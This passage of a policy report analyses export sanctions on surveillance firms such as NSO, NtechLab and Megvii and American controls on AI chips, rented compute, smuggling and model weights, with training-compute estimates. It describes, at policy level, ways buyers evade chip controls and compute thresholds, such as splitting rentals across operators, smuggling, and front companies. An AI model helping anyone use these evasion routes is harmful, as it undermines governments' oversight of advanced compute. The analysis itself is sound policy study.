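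Accounts of NSO's later finances conflict. Its chief executive testified that it lost $9 million in 2023 and $12 million in 2024 and had $5.1 million left in the bank (Calcalist). Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* cites people familiar with the company who said it had recovered to nearly breaking even, or even a slight profit. The executive had reason to make the company look poor because he was trying to reduce a damages award, while a company looking for a buyer has reason to present its finances favorably. In both accounts, NSO lost money for years after the listing.

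### New owners, continued infections

NSO responded to its listing mostly by changing who owned and represented it. American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds bought the company in 2025 for tens of millions of dollars, and that November NSO appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as chairman. The new owners want the listing lifted so NSO can more easily sell to federal agencies and buy American equipment, according to Globes' *NSO appoints ex-US Ambassador David Friedman as chair*.

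Panagiotopoulos (2026) calculates in *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. That is more than it had in the bank at the end of 2024. Approaches to both the Biden and Trump administrations, including some from the Israeli prime minister's office, failed.

Commerce published its reason for listing NSO, although people close to the company complain that officials "never explained" the decision. But Commerce has not published a list of reforms that would satisfy it. NSO has also made its own reforms hard to judge. Its January 2026 transparency report leaves out how many customers the company rejected, investigated, suspended or dropped over abuses, figures that earlier reports had included (*Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*).

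Meanwhile, Pegasus remained in use. Citizen Lab's *Pegasus Spyware Infection of Serbian Pro-Democracy Student Activist* (2026) found traces of a zero-click infection from December 2025 and January 2026. *Spyware found on devices belonging to prominent Serbian critics as elections loom* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers later confirmed a 2026 infection on a device belonging to the rector of the University of Belgrade, who had backed anti-corruption protests.

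These infections don't show when the customer bought Pegasus or who ordered the attacks. But this kind of spyware relies on flaws that phone makers keep fixing, so a copy delivered in 2021 would be unlikely to work in 2026 without updates. NSO was therefore probably still supporting the customer more than four years after its listing.

A court case shows how hard it is to check a spyware company's promises. In 2025 an American judge barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp and ordered it to pay $4.4 million. WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced in June 2026 that it was seeking a contempt ruling over new phishing attempts (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta takes legal action against Israeli spyware firm NSO*). Its investigator had linked 23 accounts to NSO, but WhatsApp would not explain how in detail because it feared helping spyware makers avoid detection. The judge denied the request in October, finding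 the evidence insufficient (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). Officials deciding whether to take NSO off the list would face the same difficulty. They can check whether Sandvine has closed its business in a country much more easily than whether a Pegasus customer has hacked a journalist.

The US government has also eased spyware sanctions without a public reform programme like Sandvine's. In December 2025 the Treasury lifted sanctions on three people it had linked to Intellexa, the group behind the Predator spyware (Insurance Journal's *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (2026)). NSO may reasonably conclude that it is worth lobbying before it gives up customers.

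### NtechLab and the Moscow cameras

NtechLab supplied face recognition for Moscow's street cameras. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and reported in March 2023 that the city's camera system had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. The European Union sanctioned NtechLab that July under its human-rights sanctions programme.

The EU froze any assets NtechLab had in member countries and barred European people and companies from providing it with money or economic resources. This is formally stricter than the Entity List, because European customers can't pay the company for software. But it doesn't bind a Russian city government, or a buyer in Asia or the Middle East.

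After the funeral of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in March 2024, the Russian rights group OVD-Info reported that police had used Moscow's cameras to trace mourners. This shows that the system still worked despite the sanctions. The city has used software from several developers, so NtechLab's algorithm may not have made the matches.

The effect of the sanctions on NtechLab's foreign sales is unclear. Many Western companies had cut ties with Russian suppliers after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, well over a year before the listing, so even a fall in its European sales would be hard to attribute to the sanctions.

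### Megvii's unexplained removal

The Pentagon added Megvii to its Section 1260H list in January 2024 and removed it a year later, along with five other companies. It said the six no longer met the requirements for listing but did not explain what had changed at Megvii.

Megvii's removal from the Pentagon's Section 1260H list therefore doesn't show that the Pentagon rewarded better conduct. The list's criteria concern military and state ties, so Megvii could in principle have stopped meeting them without giving up any police work. The Pentagon may also have decided that its evidence would not survive a lawsuit. Xiaomi, the Chinese phone maker, got off an earlier Pentagon list in 2021 after a judge blocked its designation. Megvii remained on the Entity List and the investment ban list, both of which cite surveillance of minorities.

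### Comparing the four

| Firm | Dependence on the sanctioning countries | Home-state demand or support | Conditions for removal | Countries imposing the measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandvine | High | Little for the abusive uses | Fairly clear from the charge | United States |
| NSO Group | Considerable | Strong Israeli support | Reason published, remedy unclear | United States |
| NtechLab | Low by 2023 | Strong | No published reform plan | 27 EU members |
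| Megvii | Some, for chips and capital | Strong | Legal criteria only | United States |

Sandvine had more reason to reform than NSO because it could give up its customers in Egypt and similar countries and still sell traffic management to phone companies in democracies. NSO has no equally harmless business to rely on, because every Pegasus customer wants to break into phones. That difference may explain the firms' responses better than the wording of their listings does.

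The number of countries taking part seems to have mattered less than what they controlled. One country's listing was enough to transform Sandvine, while 27 countries acting together had little influence over a company whose main customers were in Russia. More countries could still help by closing off alternative suppliers and markets, but none of these cases tests that directly.

Sandvine's record shows that a firm can reform under sanctions, but one case can't show how often firms will. Sandvine had both clear terms for removal and a dependence on Western markets, so its success doesn't show whether clear terms alone would have been enough. A fairer test would be to offer a published, checkable route off the list to a firm with strong demand at home. Hikvision would have been a candidate when it gave up its Xinjiang contracts in 2024, but the Pentagon's 2026 listing rests partly on state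 ownership, which the company can't end by refusing police contracts.

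## Controls on AI chips: what carries over and what they have achieved

Training a strong face-recognition network takes about two days on one good processor, while a leading language model can occupy tens of thousands of processors for months. A ban that lets a few hundred chips through has therefore failed completely against face recognition, but it may still hold back leading language models.

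A short calculation shows the size of the difference. A developer trains a face network by passing photographs through it, comparing its output with the right answer and adjusting it. If the network needs 24 billion operations to process one photograph, learning from that photograph takes about three times as many, because working out the adjustments costs roughly twice as much as the first pass. For 17 million photographs and 20 passes through the whole set, the total is:

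24 billion × 3 × 17 million × 20 ≈ 2.5 × 10^19 operations

Software never keeps a chip fully busy, so this estimate assumes that Nvidia's A100 runs at 40% of its rated 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 125 trillion. At that rate, one A100 would train the face network in 55 hours. A run of 10^26 operations, a common legal threshold for the most advanced models, would take 10,000 A100s about two and a half years. At the $10 an hour that AI-Galaxy of Shanghai charged for eight A100s, the face network would cost about $70 to train and the larger run about $280 million.

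### Checking the inputs

*WebFace260M* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) lists ResNet-100, a widely used 100-layer network, at 12.1 billion operations per photograph. Vision papers usually count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, but chipmakers count them as two, so the figure comparable to Nvidia's ratings is about 24 billion. Zhu and colleagues trained all their networks for 20 passes through the training data.

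The 17 million photographs are a public training set called Glint360K, which shows 360,000 people. In *Partial FC*, An, Zhu and colleagues (2020) trained on it for 600,000 steps of 512 photographs each, or about 18 passes. They used eight RTX 2080 Ti cards, which Nvidia sold mainly for video games. The calculation leaves out the network's final layer, which distinguishes the 360,000 people, but including it would add only about 1.5%.

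The 40% figure is the least certain input. Zhu and colleagues took 233 hours to train ResNet-100 on 42 million photographs using a machine with eight graphics processors, or only about 9 trillion useful operations per second per chip. Even at that speed, one chip would finish training on the smaller dataset in a month, and eight would take four days.

A network of this size is accurate enough to matter. In *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021), a 100-layer network trained on Glint360K correctly matched 97.3% of pairs on a difficult public benchmark, at a setting that allowed one false match in 10,000. Zhu and colleagues also entered a 200-layer network, trained on the 42 million photographs, in NIST's one-to-one test, where it came third of 430 entries, one place above Dahua's. By the same arithmetic, training the 200-layer network took about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, the equivalent of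 11 days on one A100.

SenseTime's own work was on a similar scale. *Towards Flops-constrained Face Recognition* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes the company's entry in a competition that capped networks at 30 billion operations per photograph. The entry used 28.25 billion, a little over twice as many as ResNet-100.

Companies train many networks and keep the best, so they need more computation than a single run uses. But even a thousand runs of the smaller network would take 2.5 × 10^22 operations, 4,000 times fewer than 10^26.

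The table compares these runs with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that the model uses 37 billion of its parameters (learned numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word) and that it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training computation is usually estimated as six operations per token for each parameter used.

| Training run | Operations | A100s needed to finish in 90 days |
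|---|---|---|
| 100-layer face network, 17 million photographs | 2.5 × 10^19 | 1 |
| 200-layer face network, 42 million photographs | 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,400 |
| 10^26 operations | 10^26 | 103,000 |

If a ban stopped nine in ten chips, a face-recognition company that wanted 100 A100s would still get ten, enough to train a new network every six hours. A laboratory that wanted 103,000 would get about 10,000, and its three-month training run would take two and a half years, by which time its competitors would have released several better models.

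SenseTime's and CloudWalk's high rankings after 2019 therefore provide almost no evidence about whether chip controls can slow large language models. The ban on those firms would have had to be nearly perfect to affect their accuracy, whereas a control on large-scale computing power (compute) can have an effect even if much of it gets through.

### Where the choke points are

Advanced AI chips also come from far fewer companies than cameras do. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and developers have spent years writing software for Nvidia's products. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the leading designs.

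TSMC in turn depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. Lithography uses light to print a circuit's pattern onto silicon, and a shorter wavelength can print finer patterns. The Netherlands has never let ASML ship an extreme ultraviolet machine to China. Chinese factories can print fairly fine patterns with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but each extra exposure raises the cost and the chance of a defect.

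Memory is the other bottleneck. A processor can only work as fast as data reaches it, so AI chips sit beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The US government restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024.

Most of these companies aren't American. The United States applies its controls to them through its foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or tools. Cooperation from the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea makes the rule much easier to enforce.

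*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains why policymakers favour compute as a target. Large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, governments can deny buyers the chips, and officials can count computing operations. None of this applies to a face recognition network trained on eight gaming cards. Ansari also warns that chip manufacturing is becoming less concentrated, so the choke points may not last.

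A government has a chance to stop a product that few companies supply, but officials still have to restrict it and check where it goes, as the American hard disks in Xinjiang's prisons showed.

### From listed buyers to listed chips

The October 2022 control on advanced chips applied to every buyer in China, listed or not, and blocked both the A100 and its successor, the H100. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this a decisive shift, because earlier restrictions had concentrated on particular firms.

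An item control applies whichever part of a company places the order, so a firm can't avoid it by buying through an unlisted subsidiary. But a supplier can redesign its product to fall outside the control. The 2022 rule covered only chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and the H800, which DeepSeek used to train V3.

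A year later Commerce blocked both products by dropping the test for data exchange. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly than the H100 but has fast memory. The H20 is poor for training but good for running a trained model, because a model generating an answer spends much of its time fetching data from memory.

In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences for the H20 as well, which left Nvidia with a multibillion-dollar charge for unsold stock. In July it reversed the decision, and in August it agreed to license sales in return for 15% of the revenue. Beijing then discouraged Chinese companies from buying the chip.

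The United States also loosened its controls on the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The H200 is far more useful for training than the H20. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began considering applications case by case the following month.

According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, pressed staff to approve H200 sales to China faster. Li (2026) reports in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that by July more Chinese buyers had licences but deliveries were negligible, and that both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade.

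Beijing's reluctance makes the effect of the American controls harder to estimate. If a Chinese company goes without an H200 because its own government wants it to buy from Huawei, the American ban isn't the direct cause of the shortage. The surveillance companies faced no similar pressure in 2019, when Huawei had only just launched its competing chip.

### The rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't legally buy advanced Nvidia processors could still rent time on them abroad, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains. Newspapers reported in March 2023 that iFlytek was training on rented A100s. The Commerce Department closed much of this loophole only on 19 November 2026.

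The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the data centre will supply significant compute to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. This definition avoids the problem with the 2019 listings, which SenseTime could argue covered only one subsidiary.

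*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold for "significant" compute as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An A100 scores 312 × 16, or about 5,000, and an H200 scores about 15,800. A data centre can therefore provide its Chinese customers with about 2,400 A100s or 760 H200s before the licence requirement applies.

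At 40% use, a cluster at that limit performs about 3 × 10^17 operations a second. It could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's in just over four months, but a run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years. Training the smaller face network would in theory take less than two minutes, so the rule does not restrict face recognition.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions". The control also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after it receives the chips. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about whether some earlier rentals were lawful are open to dispute.

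A Chinese company could try to stay under the limit by renting 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, because the rule adds together only data centres that share work over a network. Splitting the chips this way makes it awkward to train one large model, but much less awkward to run many copies of a finished one. Ansari notes that customers can also divide their work like this to stay below the threshold at which a provider would report them.

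The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the products and videos people see online. They can run on the same chips as language models, so someone has to check what the chips are used for. According to Ansari, software can recognise AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic with 95% accuracy when the data centre cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Telling one kind of AI from another would presumably be harder.

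A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that buyers will pass them on. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A third part makes it harder for foreign chip designers to have advanced processors manufactured without American approval.

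Commerce also formally withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing system that it never enforced. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, though the bureau normally writes its own rules.

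The first effects were commercial. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled within about two weeks of the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia told partners to halt server shipments to four South-East Asian countries, and banks paused related loans. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train more of their models in China and run them abroad. Two weeks is too short to tell how much of this business will move to a licensed provider.

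### How many chips got through

Smuggling adds to the chips that Chinese companies can rent or legally buy. In 2025, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a middle estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled into China in 2024, but outsiders knew so little that its estimates ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

Restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China, according to SemiAnalysis data reported by AIAIAI.FYI. A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, or roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip with cooling, so the total would be about a million chips. It would be lower if many are newer models that use more power. This estimate is much larger than the older one, but the two aren't directly comparable because the older one covers a single year.

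A tenth of those chips, gathered in one place, could complete a 10^26 training run in about a month. If SemiAnalysis is roughly right, the controls have not stopped China from training a model of that size. The controls may still limit how many such models Chinese companies can train, how many experiments they can run first and how many customers they can serve. American companies are building single sites that draw more than a gigawatt, so the whole smuggled stock would fill about one or two of them.

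Buyers evading the chip controls use the same methods as the surveillance firms, which bought through subsidiaries and foreign middlemen, but the quantities are far larger. Moving and running a million processors requires warehouses, customs papers and data centres with their own power supply, all of which leave evidence. Members of Congress are now asking whether officials made good use of that evidence. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have requested records on an investigation in Singapore into whether Nvidia chips were diverted.

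Mechanisms built into the chips could improve tracking. Ansari assesses 20 proposals, including meters that would count a chip's operations and stop it at a licensed limit. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that record its activity, but engineers designed them to find faults, and a hostile owner could tamper with them. A secure meter would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. Until then, as Ansari points out, export controls rely on officials being able to verify who is using a chip, but don't give them any means of doing so.

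### What Huawei can make

Chinese factories could eventually make smuggling unnecessary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, though he was defending the controls and so had a reason to give a low number. Bloomberg reported three months later that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 of its leading processor, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Even that target is small beside Nvidia's output of millions of more powerful chips a year.

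Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China. In 2024 TSMC discovered that dies it had made for another Chinese chip designer, Sophgo, had ended up in a Huawei processor. CSIS later put the number of these dies at more than two million, enough for a million of Huawei's 910C processors, which use two each. A single front company had obtained them from TSMC, the most important choke point in the industry.

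That case involved the same weakness as the Entity List, since TSMC was free to supply a customer not named on the list. The tighter manufacturing rules of 2025 and 2026 largely respond to that weakness. They presume that an advanced chip is restricted unless the manufacturer can show otherwise, so a new company name no longer helps a buyer avoid the controls.

With that source closed, Huawei's growth depends on how many working chips its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, can make without ASML's best machines, and on where Huawei can get high-bandwidth memory. The quick replacement of American processors in cameras is a poor guide to how soon China will replace Nvidia, because the designers who replaced those processors could still use TSMC and Huawei can't.

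### The gap between Chinese and American models

Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score for each model. In January 2026 it calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The chip controls were in force throughout that period, and the gap stayed between four and 14 months.

The gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays the same. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. If Chinese models stayed seven months behind throughout, their gap in points would now be nearly twice as large.

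Neither number isolates the effect of the chip controls. American laboratories had more money and an earlier start, so they might have led even without the controls. Chinese developers can also narrow the gap by training on the outputs of American models (distillation), which takes much less compute than matching them independently. Tests measure how good a company's best model is, but a chip shortage may first limit how many people can use it at once.

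### Kaplan's disclosure and fixed thresholds

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published information about how much compute leading models need. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms and argues that training compute is no longer enough to judge what a model can do.

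A model can also improve without any change to the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the usual measure of prediction does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at prediction but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. Radar Digital presents these scores as an example of what reinforcement learning can add.

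This is awkward for laws that identify dangerous models by the amount of computation used to train them. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and other rules begin at 10^26. A developer could now build one of the world's best models with fewer than 10^26 operations. Raising the European threshold to that level, as some researchers have proposed, would exclude many of the models the law is meant to cover.

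backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws a gloomier conclusion. Several plans for an international agreement assume that inspectors could watch every cluster big enough to train a dangerous model, and the pseudonymous writer fears that smaller, unwatched clusters will soon be enough. Another user replied that Kaplan had written "most" models, so Anthropic's largest could still have exceeded 10^26.

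Chip controls are less exposed to this problem because they limit the speed and number of chips, not the size of a run. But as algorithms improve, a fixed limit still becomes less restrictive each year unless officials lower it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the 760 H200s that a data centre may rent to Chinese customers without a licence will be able to do as much work a year from now as about 4,500 can do today.

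But better algorithms help everyone who learns about them, and a company with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many experiments. A government will find it harder each year to stop a rival from ever reaching a given level of capability, but the total number of chips still matters if the government wants to keep the rival some distance behind.

### Did the controls buy time?

Supporters of the controls can cite Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, who told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. SenseTime, by contrast, assured investors in 2021 that its blacklisting had caused no material harm. Both had reason to say what they did, since a founder may like to advertise a handicap and a firm selling shares has to sound healthy. But their hardware needs support the contrast, because DeepSeek's models needed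 thousands of processors while SenseTime's face networks needed only a handful.

On this view, the controls can be useful without stopping every chip. Smugglers charge more, deliver late and offer no repairs. Customers can lose access to rented chips when the rules change, as those in South-East Asia have just found. Huawei can't yet make up the shortfall. Every extra month matters if American developers use it to improve their models' safety or their own defences, especially when progress is fast.

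Albertson and colleagues measured lasting revenue losses at sanctioned surveillance firms, which suggests that controls can hurt firms even when some restricted goods get through. But it was hard to prove that sanctions delayed SenseTime's work, and no public record shows which Chinese language models had to wait for hardware. Chinese models' seven-month lag is consistent with effective controls, but also with an American lead that would have existed without them.

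The controls have most clearly limited scale, and there is good evidence that China has less compute than it would otherwise have bought. Legal deliveries of the best chips have been close to zero, Huawei's output is small, and even a million smuggled processors would be a modest share of what American companies own. These facts are weaker evidence that China's best models are worse as a result, particularly now that Anthropic has trained some of the world's best models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

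### Did they drive efficiency and substitution?

Critics reply that because chips were scarce, Chinese developers learned to do more with fewer of them, and Huawei gained customers it would never have won from Nvidia. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that his company's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero. Chinese laboratories have also released strong models that anyone can download, which spreads their technology abroad and makes it less dependent on American suppliers.

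Jin and colleagues offer the most systematic evidence for this. They counted how often developers copied, or "forked", language-model projects on the software site GitHub to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, Chinese-linked projects gained an average of 0.143 forks a week and American-linked ones 0.012. The difference was greatest around the export controls that directly limited compute. After 2022, Chinese researchers also worked more on compressing models and making them more efficient to adapt and run.

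The timing fits an effect of the controls, but ChatGPT could also explain the increase in forks. OpenAI released it less than two months after the October 2022 controls, and developers everywhere began to work on language models. Comparing Chinese with American projects removes some of that effect but not all of it, because Chinese developers had less access to ChatGPT and so more reason to want a model they could run themselves. Jin and colleagues also find that Beijing was promoting open-source software before the controls. An increase of 0.143 forks a week is one extra copy of each project every seven weeks, and forks measure interest, not ability.

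DeepSeek, the critics' favourite example, supports their case less than it seems to. It trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to fit a gap in the 2022 rule. V3 shows that a skilled team can build an excellent model with about 2,000 nearly unrestricted chips, but not that the team could have done so without them.

Kaplan's account of Anthropic is a larger problem for the efficiency argument. The company faced no chip ban and still improved its algorithms rapidly, because more efficient training lets any laboratory do more. Chinese developers would have had the same incentive with twice as many chips. The controls probably did more to change which kinds of efficiency they worked on, such as getting the most from slow connections between processors, than to make them work on efficiency at all.

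The evidence from surveillance sanctions better supports the argument about substitution. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that Chinese suppliers to blacklisted companies gained from the listings. Huawei and SMIC should gain even more from a protected market the size of the one Nvidia has lost, because Beijing is steering buyers towards them.

But those suppliers mostly made things that several companies already knew how to make. Money and loyal customers can speed up work on lithography and memory, but ASML and the memory makers still needed decades, and China has been trying to build both industries since well before 2022. Selling H200s to China was partly meant to keep its companies dependent on Nvidia. Washington eased some of the scarcity it had created, but few sales followed because Beijing discouraged the purchases.

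## Controls on AI models: weights, access and copying

Chip controls limit how many AI models a rival can train and run. A government can also try to restrict trained models in three ways. It can limit the transfer of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, because anyone who has them can run the model. It can limit hosted access, where the owner keeps the weights on its own servers and customers send requests over the internet. Or it can try to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

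| Target | What a rule would restrict | Who can enforce it | How a breach shows | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Sending the file abroad, or letting foreign staff handle it | Mainly the developer's security team, with export officials for open transfers | A large unexplained upload, a leaked copy, or nothing at all | No |
| Hosted access | Serving certain customers or countries | The company running the model | Account, payment and ownership records | Yes, within hours |
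| Distillation | Training a rival model on the answers | The company running the model, with officials punishing offenders later | Many accounts sending similar requests | Only for future copying |

### Licensing face-recognition software

In July 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring licences to export face-recognition systems and software. Unlike the 2019 listings, which kept American parts from Chinese companies, this control would have restricted sales of American face recognition to foreign buyers. Beraja and his co-authors had found many such sales, so the control would have affected an existing trade.

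In its Federal Register notice, BIS said it was targeting systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning, but its proposed control list entry was wider. The entry covered "facial recognition systems" in general, along with software designed to analyse and match facial features, but exempted products that only detect people or confirm that someone may use a device or enter a building. In effect, BIS drew the line between one-to-many identification and one-to-one verification.

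That line is hard to maintain because the same neural network can do both jobs. A programmer could add the database search in an afternoon. BIS would have exempted only software made "solely" for detection or authentication. This would have helped, but a product's legal status would still have depended partly on how the seller packaged it. Exporters would have needed licences for most countries, according to the National Law Review, so the rule would have covered many harmless sales.

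The proposal also included an end-user control. Exporters would have needed a licence to send anything on the Commerce Control List to police and security bodies in countries that were under an American arms embargo, such as China, or that Washington embargoed or considered sponsors of terrorism. BIS defined these bodies as those with authority to "arrest, detain, monitor, search, or use force", and included contractors that run data centres, forensic laboratories or prisons for them. Officials would no longer have had to list each police bureau by name, as they did with the twenty in Xinjiang. BIS expected the whole rule to lead to fewer than 200 licence applications.

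Exporters had warned against controlling the software itself. When BIS consulted on the idea in 2020, half of the 22 comments it received favoured controls on uses and users instead. Commenters argued that face recognition was already widespread, that a technical definition would soon be out of date, and that a broad rule would cover products such as cars that recognise their owners. BIS still proposed both kinds of control. In September 2024 it gave the public more time to comment (BIS, 2024), and the Biden administration left office four months later without issuing a final rule.

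The European Union had already chosen a definition based on purpose. Its dual-use regulation, in force since September 2021, defines "cyber-surveillance items" as products specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Even if such a product is not on the EU's control list, the exporter needs a licence once a national authority warns that a buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human-rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authority.

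Guidance from the European Commission in October 2024 explains how this applies to face recognition. The technology does not automatically count, because it has other uses such as authentication. But software for analysing stored video may count if its makers designed it for covert surveillance, which the Commission defines as surveillance that people cannot detect and so cannot avoid. A visible street camera might therefore qualify, since passers-by don't know that software is identifying them. The guidance isn't binding, and national authorities have to hear about a sale before they can warn anyone.

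Both definitions assume that a product has a recognisable function, but a language model has many. The same weights can summarise a contract, write software or flag a complaint about corrupt police, so a definition broad enough to cover flagging complaints would cover every capable model. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that AI systems contain no special hardware or software that officials could restrict without also restricting ordinary computing. It argues that training data sets a model apart, and that governments should concentrate on keeping personal data out of it. American officials instead defined models by size.

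### The control on closed weights

In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced the first American export control on model weights, as part of its AI Diffusion Rule. It applied to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, if training took at least 10^26 operations. Exporters would have needed permission to send the weights to many countries. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg notes that the rule also covered some weights produced abroad, if the model was trained on advanced chips made with American technology.

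A threshold based on the number of computing operations is much easier to apply than a definition based on function, because a developer knows how much computation it used. But computation is a poor measure of ability, and according to Kaplan, the threshold would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. The category for model weights stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. BIS deleted it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted rented chips, according to Morrison Foerster. Weights no longer have their own entry on the control list, but end-user controls still apply to them as American technology. For example, a developer would need a licence to send closed weights to Beijing SenseTime.

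The withdrawal probably changed little in practice. Developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to produce, and thieves would ignore a licence requirement. The control would have mattered mainly when a developer wanted to install a copy of its model in a foreign data centre.

Theft is also much harder to notice than chip smuggling. A model with three trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about three terabytes and fits on an ordinary hard disk. Someone could copy it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in less than seven hours, and the only trace may be a line in the developer's network records.

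Someone who steals a model's weights has the whole model permanently. Attackers who only query the model over the internet can recover training data and even some parameters, but they get only part of the model or an imitation of its behaviour, and they need effort and continued access. Khlaaf and her co-authors therefore go too far when they consider restrictions on weights futile because of such attacks. Their argument does show that protecting the weights isn't enough if anyone can query the model.

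### Open weights

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download. The 2025 control excluded these models, and American export rules generally don't apply to published software. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exemption with the constitutional protection of free access to information. A government could forbid its developers to publish future models, but it can't recall copies already on thousands of computers.

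The same limit helped the surveillance firms, because the Entity List could not stop them from getting published network designs and training photographs. Open weights give a firm more than a published design does, because someone else has already paid to train the model.

Users can also improve a model after its release. Jin and colleagues compared official open-weight models with versions that other developers had trained further. The best of these versions matched or beat the official release in every size class, and small models gained the most. Stopping new releases would therefore not keep abilities at their present level.

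Many of the leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so the problem for the United States has become one of imports. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that businesses across the US economy already use these models, mostly because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best ones. Its chairmen compare them with Huawei's network equipment. Small American carriers bought that equipment for similar reasons, and the federal government later paid billions of dollars to remove it.

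The comparison suggests that a ban on using Chinese AI models would be harder to enforce than the ban on Hikvision's cameras. An inspector can read the label on a camera, and each new camera model needs an FCC approval number. But a company can download a Chinese AI model, train it further and sell it inside a product under another name. The committee found much of the use of Chinese models hard to track, and one group of its recommendations aims to find out which models are running where.

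The White House has so far avoided a general ban. In July 2026 it defended open-weight models while accusing the Chinese developer Moonshot of copying Anthropic's technology, as Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported. That position would let officials punish a company for how it trained a model without forbidding Americans to use open models.

### The June 2026 order on Fable and Mythos

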